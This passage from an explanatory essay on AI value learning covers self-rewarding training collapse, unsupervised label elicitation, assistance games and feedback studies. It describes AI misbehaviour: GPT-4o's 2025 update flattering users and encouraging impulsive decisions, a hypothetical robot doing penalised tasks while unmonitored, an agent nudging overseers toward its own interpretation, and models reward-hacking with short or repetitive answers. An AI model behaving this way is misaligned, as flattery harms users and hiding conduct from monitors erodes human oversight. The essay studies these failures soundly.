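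Byrnes's critic worries more about outcomes that no past reward covers. Two people could live similar lives, respond to the same pleasures and pains, and treat their neighbours equally well. Yet one might conclude that any mind that can suffer matters, including a computer program, and the other that only flesh-and-blood humans do. In the critic's view, nothing in their everyday experience would have rewarded one conclusion over the other, but the difference could matter enormously if they could decide what kinds of minds should exist.

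Byrnes thinks human social drives respond to more than outward behaviour, and he answered that merely believing a program is suffering could be unpleasant. If so, people's innate rewards apply to some distant outcomes before anyone has experienced them. But he agreed with the critic that nobody knows how to write a reward function that could be trusted to judge the behaviour of an AI far more capable than people.

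The household robot could also face a distant outcome without becoming much more capable. After a few years, the child might prefer the robot's company to that of other children. The robot could learn to predict this preference and even to cause it, but the camera that counted stored objects never gave it any evidence about whether the preference would be good for her.

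## What happens when language models train on their own judgements

The household robot with the broken camera could still grade its own work and treat the grade as its reward. Researchers have tried this many times with language models, which can quickly write thousands of answers and judge them. Most of the experiments use mathematics problems, because researchers can leave the correct answers out of training and use them afterwards to check whether the model improved. Nobody has a similar list of correct answers for questions about what is good.

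### Rewards for confidence and agreement

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One way to reward confidence is to average the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens it chose:

r = (1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the probability the model gave to token t. Suppose the model writes two three-token answers, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 in the first and 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 in the second. The first answer receives a reward of −0.14 and the second −0.57, so training makes answers like the first more likely.

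Another method rewards agreement. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns:

r = 1 if its final answer is the most common one among the attempts, and 0 otherwise

If the model works out 17 × 24 eight times and gets 408 five times, 398 twice and 418 once, the five attempts that reached 408 each get a reward of 1. This is sensible because there are many ways to get a multiplication wrong, so correct attempts are more likely to agree than mistaken ones. But if the model often makes the same mistake, most of its attempts may agree on a wrong answer and get a reward of 1.

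### How a favourite answer takes over

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability 0.6, and this answer wins every vote. Training tries to raise the expected reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference, which is the model as it was at the start of the round. With a penalty weight of β, the best new probability p′ for the favourite answer follows from a standard formula that He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, apply to majority votes:

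p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, the factor e^(1/β) is about 2.72. After one round, the probability is 0.6 × 2.72 / (0.6 × 2.72 + 0.4) = 0.80. The updated model becomes the reference for the next round, which raises the probability to 0.92. Real training takes only a small step in each round, so the probability rises more slowly.

This calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model gives the right one with probability 0.3. The table compares majority voting with a checker that rewards the right answer.

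| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote: wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Majority vote: right answer | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Outside checker: wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Outside checker: right answer | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

Training on the majority vote makes a model's most likely answers more likely, without adding any information about which answers are right. Researchers call this effect *sharpening*. The robot made a similar mistake when it treated its own decision to clear away a tower as evidence that towers should be cleared away.

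He and colleagues prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update raises its probability, that probability approaches 1. They extend the analysis to other internal rewards, including rewards for confidence. They also observed this effect on four individual problems, drawing 1,024 answers at each step. The winning answer's share of the draws started between 7% and 15% on each problem and exceeded 98% after 50 steps.

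Sharpening can still improve a model's score. Suppose that on 70 problems out of 100, a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6. On the other 30, it gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.3. Its expected score is 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.3 = 51. After complete sharpening, it always gives its most likely answer, so it scores 70. If its most likely answer were right on only 30 of the problems, sharpening would lower its score from 39 to 30.

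The model in the first case learned nothing new about any problem. The original model could already have scored 70 by attempting each question many times and taking the most common answer.

### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on problems from American mathematics competitions. At first, training on majority votes worked as well as training on correct answers, and sometimes better. As training went on, the model's attempts increasingly agreed with each other, so its reward kept rising, but its accuracy fell.

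The researchers tried five internal rewards and varied four settings, including the strength of the penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Nearly every version eventually got worse. With the most stable settings they found, performance collapsed after about 1,000 training steps, or about four passes through the problems. They suggest that this limit is fundamental and that better engineering wouldn't remove it. The failure of so many different versions makes that more likely but doesn't prove it.

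The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens gets a reward of 0.35 and an answer of 100 tokens gets less than 0.0001, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two rewards based on averages led it to repeat itself, since repeating likely words easily raises the average. Majority voting lasted longer, as did *self-certainty*, a reward for next-token probabilities that are far from equal.

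Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had found a similar rise and fall with three confidence rewards. Models that had only been pretrained generally improved for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below their starting level. One model that specialised in mathematics kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little or got worse.

The models' early gains came mostly from following instructions better, and their reasoning improved only slightly. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that words like "but", "wait" and "because" became rarer during training. A model is often unsure what to write where these words appear, so rewarding confidence discourages it from using them. But it might also use these words to question or explain a step, which may be why the models' reasoning later got worse.

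The two groups disagree about how a model's initial uncertainty affects this training. In *No Free Lunch*, models that spread their probabilities more widely had more to gain, but He and colleagues found that such models collapsed sooner than more confident models from the same families. Both findings could be right, because an uncertain model has more room for sharpening, but its most probable answers may also be wrong more often.

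To compare models, He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the rewards matched those that correct answers would have produced. With settings chosen to speed up the process, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to reach this point. Models that took longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on correct answers.

He and colleagues recommend this as a test that is easy to run and needs no correct answers. But they define the collapse by comparing rewards with correct answers, so someone needs those answers to see when it happens. The model's own reward can't be used to detect the collapse because it keeps rising.

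### Small and unfamiliar sets of problems

Training on fewer problems can prevent the collapse. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Its performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller tests three times with different random choices and got the same pattern.

They think that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much in general. Their evidence is that, after 600 steps, a model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point as one trained on 32.

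Internal rewards are useful for adapting a model to a particular task. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on the same 40 competition problems they used to test it, without showing it the answers. Its accuracy on those problems rose and stayed up, and it also improved on a different competition.

The strangest result came from training a model on 32 problems for which almost all of its majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the rewarded answers was right, but the model still got better at other problems from two competitions. This may be partly because, as *No Free Lunch* argues, much of the early gain comes from following instructions. Even an example with a wrong answer can teach a model to finish its calculation and state a clear result.

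He and colleagues also used the confidence reward to train 25 separate copies of the model, each on a single problem. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. In two cases it switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and in one case from right to wrong.

The researchers then trained the model on one problem at a time from a set of six on which its most confident attempts were mostly wrong, and tested it on two other problems. It learned to answer both correctly. But the model had already corrected itself on these two problems in the earlier experiment, so the researchers knew that it was more confident in the right answers to them. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one problem to another. This helps on the new problem if the model is more confident in right answers there, which it can't find out from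 its confidence alone.

### A more selective reward

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang et al., October 2026) described a way to delay or reduce the collapse. It started from an older method that rewards a model's average certainty over a whole answer. With that method, two of the paper's three models became more certain while their accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell to zero.

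An average certainty score can hide a step that the model guessed, because a long stretch of routine algebra may offset it. Lu and colleagues therefore sort the certainty scores of all the tokens in an answer from highest to lowest and divide the sorted list into several overlapping or separate windows. When they compare two answers to the same problem, one beats the other if it is more certain in enough of the windows. An answer earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other answers. They leave out answers that are too short to compare.

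Three small models were trained on mathematics problems and tested on 12 sets of mathematics and science questions. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | Average certainty | Selective method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 24.7 | 24.9 | 26.2 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion) | 24.0 | 34.5 | 39.2 | 36.1 |
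| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 39.2 | 43.5 | 45.3 | 43.8 |

The figures for the selective method come from the end of training, while those for the other methods come from their best point during training, which favours the other methods. The selective method still beat training on correct answers for two of the three models. On the Llama model, simple majority voting scored 27.1%, higher than the selective method.

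A model can learn more from its own certainty than from the correct answers. One possible reason is that when all of its attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, a checker gives them the same reward, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Ranking the attempts by certainty can still mark some as better than others. Rewarding certainty may also favour clearer reasoning, which a check of the final answer ignores.

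So the decline after the first few steps isn't inevitable. But the selective method depends on certainty being a good guide to quality, and Lu and colleagues tested it only on questions with definite answers.

### What an outside check adds

In the number puzzle Countdown, a player might have to make 24 from 3, 5 and 9. A solution such as 3 × 5 + 9 is easier to check than to find. In a study by He and colleagues, models wrote solutions to such puzzles, judged whether each was correct, and trained on their own verdicts.

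This worked much better than a confidence reward. After about 200 steps, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that it would accept. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model really solved continued to rise. A version already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

This reward is internal feedback in the sense used here, because the model produced the verdicts, although He and colleagues class it as external. It worked because people had supplied an exact definition of success and the model was already good enough at arithmetic to apply it. The researchers expect checkers outside the model, such as programs that verify proofs, to allow much longer training, because these checkers don't become less reliable as the model changes.

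*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) tested the difference between closed and checked learning in a system much simpler than a language model. The system searches a list of 11,250 rules for the one that generated a particular sequence of 0s and 1s. It starts with the first eight digits, which usually fit several rules. For instance, 01010101 could come from a rule that always alternates or from one that changes its pattern later.

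The system received one more digit in each of 14 rounds. In the closed version, the digit came from the rule the system currently preferred. In the other two, the researchers supplied the true digit, at a random position in one and at the position where the leading rules disagreed most in the other. They repeated this for 48 hidden rules.

| Source of the new digits | Accuracy on 64 further digits | Hidden rules found |
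|---|---|---|
| The system's preferred rule | 0.538 | 2.1% |
| True digits at random positions | 0.990 | 87.5% |
| True digits where the rules disagreed most | 1.000 | 100% |

The closed version's accuracy stayed close to 0.5 throughout, which is about what guessing would give. A digit generated by the preferred rule can never count against that rule. In all three versions, the preferred rule agreed with every digit the system had accepted, so the system couldn't have used this agreement to tell whether it was improving.

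Zenil and colleagues also consider a model that receives no reward and only learns to imitate its own answers. In theory it would stay the same, because it already matches itself exactly, but in practice it learns from a limited sample. If it draws eight answers, one with a probability of 0.6 might come up four times or six, and the next version would learn that frequency as the new probability. Over many rounds, one answer replaces the others by chance, so the model can lose its range of answers without getting any better.

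Zenil and colleagues point out that chess programs can learn by playing against themselves, without human examples, so these results don't mean that a system needs a constant supply of them.

### Judging which answer is better

In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. These judgements replace many of the human comparisons that would otherwise train a reward model. Self-rewarding language models, which another group described in 2024, grade their own answers and learn to prefer those they graded higher. In both methods, people first describe what a good answer is like.

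Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, reduced that description to a single sentence and used no human labels. Their method starts with a model that has only been through pretraining and a list of claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". It looks for a set of true and false labels that fit together, which means that the model can predict each label from the others and that no two labels contradict each other. The score for a set of labels is:

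U = α × (sum of log P(each label | all the other labels)) − (number of contradictions)

The weight α sets how much predictability counts.

This example uses four claims about keeping a toddler safe. The first is that coins are safer on a high shelf than in an open dish, and the second is the opposite. The third is that a medicine cupboard is safer locked than open, and the fourth is the opposite. The probabilities below are invented, and α is 1.

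| Labels for the four claims | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true, false | 0.9 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, true, false, true | 0.5 | 0 | −2.77 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.2 | 0 | −6.44 |
| True, true, true, true | 0.8 | 2 | −2.89 |

The third set scores badly because it mixes two standards. The fourth is easy to predict because every label is the same, but its labels contradict each other. The second reverses every label in the first, so it is just as consistent, and it scores lower only because the model has learned from human writing what people mean by "safer". If the claims had used an invented word instead, there would have been much less basis for scoring the first set above the second.

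There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the method builds one gradually. It begins with about eight random labels, then picks another claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the others. It then repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises and sometimes if it falls, though less often as the search goes on. Because the method can return to earlier claims, it can correct bad initial labels. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

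The researchers then trained the model on the labels it had produced. It judged claims about which of two responses was more helpful and harmless with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on people's labels. Each human training label came from one person, but accuracy was measured against the majority verdict of four people. Training on its own labels therefore made the model slightly better at predicting a group's verdict than training on individuals' labels did.

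Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. They had the pretrained model label 5,000 pairs of outputs according to which was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train the assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant in the same way, but with a reward model based on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products.

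The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models rather than from people. The experiment therefore shows that an assistant trained on a pretrained model's labels can score about as well with such a reward model as one trained on human labels. It is weaker evidence that people would like the two assistants equally well.

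The method can't teach a model a preference that the model has no way to guess. Wen and colleagues showed this with a test designed to make the method fail. They imagined someone who likes poems about the sun, and counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in every pair. They asked the model only which poem was better, without telling it about this preference, and its answers were no more accurate than chance. In the same way, the robot could not guess whether this family wants the child's towers left up overnight.

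### When the wrong feature stands out

A set of labels can fit together well and still measure the wrong thing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, using several related methods on Llama models. Some prompt the model for a judgement, and others try to read one from its internal activity. They didn't test Wen and colleagues' method, but they included one that needs less compute and labels examples repeatedly with the help of its own earlier labels. Earlier work had found that the two methods' labels were about equally accurate.

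In one test, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a mathematics problem from two options. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the researchers added a note that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seem to have treated the character's agreement as a sign of correctness, and agreement, like correctness, makes labels easy to predict from one another.

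Another test used political statements that fact-checkers had rated. The researchers asked which statements were true, but political leaning was more salient to the model, and almost every method's verdicts matched the statements' leaning better than their truth.

A second difficulty arises when nearly all the examples are of one kind. This is common in safety work, where most of an AI system's actions are harmless and the aim is to catch the exceptions. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. They scored each method by how often it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75.

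One method did reach 0.87 with the larger of two models, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. It had learned from easy questions with human-supplied answers, so the shortage of malicious examples didn't affect it. Imbalance wasn't always harmful, since two methods did as well as usual or better on mathematics problems when every solution in training was wrong.

Their last test mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about how society ought to be. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims scores near the middle. The researchers measured the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which would be about half if a method were equally confident about both kinds of claim. The share was below 60% for every method that worked without labels for these examples, including some that were good at the mathematics.

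Canavan and colleagues also tried combining the verdicts of many methods, and adding some easy examples with known answers. Both sometimes helped, but neither was reliable. Some of their tests are artificial, and they didn't retrain the models, so a method that involves retraining might perform better. They worry mainly that people will want to use these methods where they have no correct labels, and so may not notice when a method fails.

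### From correct answers to good ones

The mathematics of sharpening is the same for any judgement a model can repeat, but there is less reason to expect sharpening to help when the judgement is about what is good.

Majority voting works in mathematics partly because correct attempts agree, while mistakes tend to differ. Mistakes about values are often repeated across attempts. If a model had learned from its training text to defend slavery, most of its attempts would defend it, and training on the majority answer would strengthen that view.

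Training a model to be more certain also makes sense for multiplication problems, which have one right answer. But if a model is split 60 to 40 on how much freedom to give a child, that split may fairly reflect how thoughtful people disagree. Sharpening would remove the disagreement and leave the model sure of the more common view.

It is also harder to notice when training on judgements about what is good has gone wrong. He et al. could see the collapse in mathematics because they had kept the correct answers. The nearest equivalent for these judgements is to ask people. Wen et al. accept that even if a model did all the labelling, people would still have to check whether it interprets its principles as they intended.

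The successful assistant relied on human help to learn what is good. Its reward model came from human writing, in which people had already judged many cases, and from three words that specified which of those judgements to use. This can greatly reduce the labelling needed when a new situation resembles cases that people have written about.

Training on its own judgements is less likely to help a model with the child who comes to prefer the robot's company to that of other children. People have written about loneliness and imaginary friends, but few have raised a child with such a robot. Suppose the model judges the friendship to be good for her with a probability of 0.55. Three rounds of rewarding its majority view would raise this to 0.96 without any new evidence about the child.

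## What human feedback adds, and where it fails

One word from a parent could give the household robot evidence about the family's wishes that it can't get by consulting itself. Suppose it gives equal odds to its two rules, the owner rule (things should be where the owner wants them) and the floor rule (the floor should be empty). It asks a parent whether to leave the child's blocks on the floor while she is building with them. The owner rule predicts a yes and the floor rule predicts a no. Parents are sometimes distracted, so suppose their answers are right 90% of the time. If the parent says yes, Bayes' rule gives:

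owner rule : floor rule = (0.5 × 0.9) : (0.5 × 0.1) = 9 : 1

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. If the possibilities have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

At odds of 9 to 1, H is 0.47 bits, so the answer removed 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A "no" would have removed just as much, but in favour of the floor rule. The robot's own record of states and actions, however long, would have removed none if it met the conditions of the earlier proof.

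An answer that is right only 60% of the time gives 0.03 bits of information. Each repeat of the question also adds less information. If the two parents make mistakes independently, a second answer from the other parent removes another 0.21 bits of uncertainty on average.

The question can help the robot choose between the rules only if it concerns a case on which they disagree. If the robot had asked whether the jacket belongs in the wardrobe, a yes would have had a probability of 0.9 under both rules, and the odds would have stayed even. The robot could still have learned from the parent's reply how reliable the parent is, because it already knows the right answer.

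People can also say more than yes or no. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's ganache and wants far more cherries but records only "4/5", so the baker can't tell what to change. A parent might tell the robot, "Yes, leave the blocks, but keep small things away from her." The first half helps the robot choose between its two rules, and the second half gives it a new one.

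### Staying unsure and asking

An agent that is certain of its reward has no reason to ask what people want. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Abram Demski describes uncertainty about values as the classic response to having no perfect measure of success. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues have mathematically modeled agents with this uncertainty.

In their *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the agent treats the reward function that its designers wrote as evidence about what they want:

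P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, training situations) × P(true reward)

The model assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. In one example, designers train a robot to cross grass and dirt, and their reward ignores lava because the training maps contain none. Many possible true rewards fit this evidence, including some that make lava harmless and some that make it terrible. A robot that stays unsure which of these is the true reward can go round lava that it might cross if it took the written reward literally.

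*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a robot work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to watch the person and ask questions. A related paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, examines when a robot would let a person stop it.

In the household example, suppose clearing away the blocks is worth 1 to the family if the floor rule is right and −1 if the owner rule is right, while leaving them is worth 0. Suppose the robot could also propose clearing them and let a parent decide, and the parent chooses correctly 90% of the time. If the robot gives the floor rule a probability of p, clearing the blocks at once has an expected value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and letting the parent decide has one of 0.9p − 0.1(1 − p) = p − 0.1.

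| Robot's probability for the floor rule | Clear the blocks at once | Leave the blocks | Let a parent decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |

The robot's goal is to do what the family wants, and it defers to the parent because the parent knows more about that. It stops deferring when it is more than 90% sure of the floor rule, because it then rates its own judgment as more reliable than the parent's. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But a robot that became 99% sure by treating its own choices as evidence would also clear the blocks without asking, even though its confidence was unjustified.

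The robot should also limit its questions, because parents don't want to answer them all day. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, David Krueger and colleagues (2016) study agents that see a reward only if they accept a penalty. If asking about the blocks carries a penalty of 0.5, it isn't worthwhile for a single tower, where the answer gains only 0.40. But if the robot will encounter 100 similar towers, the same answer gains 40 in total. Calculating this long-term value exactly is impractical even in simple problems with a few levers to choose from, so Krueger and colleagues tested approximate methods.

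*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Simone Parisi and colleagues, 2024) covers cases where there is sometimes nobody to ask. Every action still has a reward, but the agent sees it only when a monitor reports it, such as a person at home or a camera that the agent has to switch on. The agent's aim includes the rewards it doesn't see. If it counted only the rewards it saw, it could avoid the penalty for clearing away towers by doing it while the parents were out.

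All of these methods depend on the agent recognising that it has something to ask about. The robot works out the value of a question from the rules it is considering. The open dish was the right place for the coin in the first flat and is acceptable under both rules as the robot understands them, so it expects a question about the coin there to be worth nothing and never asks.

Suppose a parent says anyway that the coin shouldn't be there. If the robot had given a probability of 1% to a third rule, which keeps small things away from toddlers, this objection would raise it to about 8%. Two more objections with independent errors would raise it to 88%. If the robot had never considered the third rule, its probability would stay at 0 however many objections it heard. The robot could notice that it was hearing "no" far more often than its rules predict and conclude that they were all wrong, but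 it still wouldn't know the right one. A language model could suggest candidate rules, or the parent could explain the objection.

### Feedback to a model that has stopped improving

In *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026) tested how much an explanation adds to a bare objection. They gave different kinds of feedback to a language model that had stopped improving by itself.

The model had to repair two real faults in published software. One affected when a function that displays file sizes switches to the next unit. The other affected how patterns for matching file names handle spaces at the end. The model revised its own code for ten rounds and settled on code that ran but failed many of the hidden tests. The researchers repeated this five times for each fault. They then had the model continue without feedback as a baseline, or with generic advice, an error report, feedback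 that didn't match the problem, or, for the second fault only, a diagnosis of the root cause.

They used three measures:

- E_shift is how far the new code is from what the model writes without feedback. For each new version, the researchers find the most similar baseline version, measure the difference, and average the results.
- ΔQ is the share of hidden tests passed with feedback, minus the share passed in the baseline.
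- E_eff = E_shift × max(ΔQ, 0), which counts a change in the code only if the code also got better.

For example, a shift of 0.5 with a gain of 0.6 gives an E_eff of 0.30, while the same shift with no gain gives 0.

| Feedback | First fault: tests passed | Second fault: tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Generic | 14.3% | 40.0% |
| Mismatched | 13.7% | 40.0% |
| Error report | 46.9% | 52.0% |
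| Diagnosis of the cause | not tried | 100% |

Generic advice changed the code considerably but did not help. The error report clearly helped with the first fault. With the second, it led to a complete repair in some runs and made the code worse in others, so the average gain could be due to chance. The diagnosis led to a complete repair in all five runs.

Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when a model revised abstracts. Targeted feedback changed the text most, with a shift of about 0.54, followed by mismatched feedback at 0.43 and generic feedback at 0.26. But only targeted feedback made the abstracts noticeably better, so an agent that changes a lot after a complaint may not have learned what was wrong.

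The amount of feedback mattered too. In another experiment, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal, with a reward only at the end. It had stalled without ever succeeding, and another 100,000 steps of practice didn't help. The researchers then gave it examples of what an expert would do, followed by the same amount of practice. It still never succeeded with 1,000 examples, but it succeeded 21% of the time with 10,000 and 66% of the time with 20,000. The expert was a program with access to the full layout, so useful feedback doesn't have to come from a person.

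Feedback also doesn't always have to be targeted. In simple search problems, 16 generic observations often led a stalled search to the best region. In a harder problem with six dimensions, 16 generic observations never did, but 16 targeted ones did 83% of the time.

The code results are case studies of two faults, which the researchers chose partly because different kinds of feedback affected them differently. They are good evidence that precise feedback can work where vague feedback fails, but they can't show how often this happens. In every experiment, somebody had also decided beforehand what counted as success, whereas a parent trying to diagnose what is wrong with the robot's values has no hidden tests to consult.

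### A flattering update to ChatGPT

People often judge only what they can see. If both parents look at the living room from the doorway, where neither can see into the dish, and tell the robot that the room is safe for the child, the second answer adds nothing about the coin. The robot might still multiply the odds by 9 twice and reach 81 to 1.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release, and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

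OpenAI trained its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

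A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9, respectively.

| Weight on main signal | Weight on users' ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Neither signal has changed, but training now favours the flattering answer.

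Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release specifically measured flattery. OpenAI weighed the positive results against the testers' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

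The case supports Silver and Sutton's distinction between judging an action before and after its consequences. If a chatbot tells a user that her plan to resign tomorrow is brave, she may give the answer a thumbs-up tonight. Her rating is good evidence that she enjoyed reading the answer, but she gave it before she could see how resigning turned out. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly explains that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

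The case also supports Byrnes's warning that approval is a signal an agent can game. Training had made the answers that users rated highly more likely, so the model didn't need a plan to manipulate anyone. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would catch advice that people come to regret, but it would be less useful if they came to depend on the flattery and stayed satisfied.

Human feedback helped cause the flattery, but expert testers also noticed that something was wrong. They couldn't say exactly what, even though they had interacted with the model at length and had a written description of how it should behave, which discouraged flattery. OpenAI decided that such doubts could block future releases even when the measurements looked good. It also added tests for flattery, which should catch the same fault next time, but it acknowledged that its tests would never catch everything.

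### When the judges change

The parents would find it harder to judge whether their daughter should spend most afternoons with the robot. They have never raised a child this way, so their answer may be right only slightly more often than a coin toss, and an answer that is right 60% of the time provides 0.03 bits of information. They might know better in five years, but by then living with the robot may also have changed what they think a good childhood is.

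Most methods for learning values assume that this second kind of change doesn't happen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, let a person's estimate of what she likes improve over time, but assume that what she likes stays the same.

In a discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests that an AI learn values in two stages. It would first learn how people currently want their lives to go, which might include having a safe place to think and talk to others. It would then learn their full values only from lives that went that way. Another participant points out that this plan assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go. The first participant agrees that he is almost certainly mistaken about that himself.

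In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes instead that a person making a decision should take a weighted average over her past, present and future selves. A past self deserves more weight if it made sacrifices for her present life, and a future self deserves more if it shares many of her present beliefs and hopes.

Suppose the parents want to decide who should read the bedtime story each night, and they can guess how good each option is by the standards they hold at different times.

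| | Past standards | Present standards | Future standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot reads | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Parent reads | 9 | 6 | 4 |

With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the robot's reading scores 7.1 and a parent's scores 6.0. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the robot's scores 5.2 and a parent's scores 7.1. Which reading scores higher therefore depends on the weights, and Pettigrew offers considerations for choosing them but no fixed formula.

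The method also gives weight to future standards, whatever they turn out to be. This may be reasonable for a person deciding alone. But a robot using the method to decide what to do for the parents could make its own interpretation look better by getting them used to that interpretation.

The parents may also disagree with each other, and then it is unclear what "right 90% of the time" means. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms suggest in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020) that there may be no fact about which of two people cares more about something. In their model, two people each estimate how much is at stake for one compared with the other, then adjust their estimates until they agree. Suppose the mother thinks that leaving the tower up matters twice as much to her as clearing it matters to the father, and he thinks it matters only half as much. If they settle on a ratio of 1.2, the tower stays.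 That ratio is a convention, and from a different starting point they might have cleared the tower away. The robot could learn to predict such conventions, but they could still be bad for someone who took no part in the bargaining, such as the child.

Even a stable, unanimous preference can leave out what the robot needs to know. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences fail to capture much of the meaning of human values, and that some values may not be comparable on a common scale. Parents who want the tower left alone might respect their daughter's project or just want to avoid a tantrum. Either reason leads to the same answer while she is building, but perhaps not once she is asleep.

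### Learning without a final authority

People learn some standards that nobody can state perfectly. Demski's main example in *Learning Normativity* is language. Children hear many sentences with mistakes in them, their teachers are sometimes wrong, and no list of grammatical rules covers every case. Yet nearly everyone learns to speak correctly, and people can often recognise and fix mistakes in their own speech. Demski wants AI systems to learn how they should behave in a similar way, from a lot of evidence, any piece of which could be wrong.

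When the robot multiplied its odds by 9, it treated the parent's answer as strong evidence that later evidence could outweigh. Demski also wants an agent to learn what feedback means. People who call something weird sometimes mean that it is unusual and sometimes that it is bad, and a person might rate things less carefully just before lunch. The robot might learn that in the evening, unlike in the morning, "leave it" means "I'm too tired to think about it."

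But the robot then needs a way to decide which interpretations are right. If its designers write down a method, the method may be wrong. If they let the robot learn the method, they have to specify how it should learn it, and so on. Demski proposes letting the system learn at every level, with people giving feedback on its reasoning as well as its answers.

*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes how this might work. A *quantilizer* is an agent that chooses at random from the best few options in a range thought to be fairly safe, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If a random option from the whole range has a probability c of causing a catastrophe, and the quantilizer chooses from the top fraction q, its risk is at most c/q. For example, if c is 0.1% and q is 10%, the risk is at most 1%.

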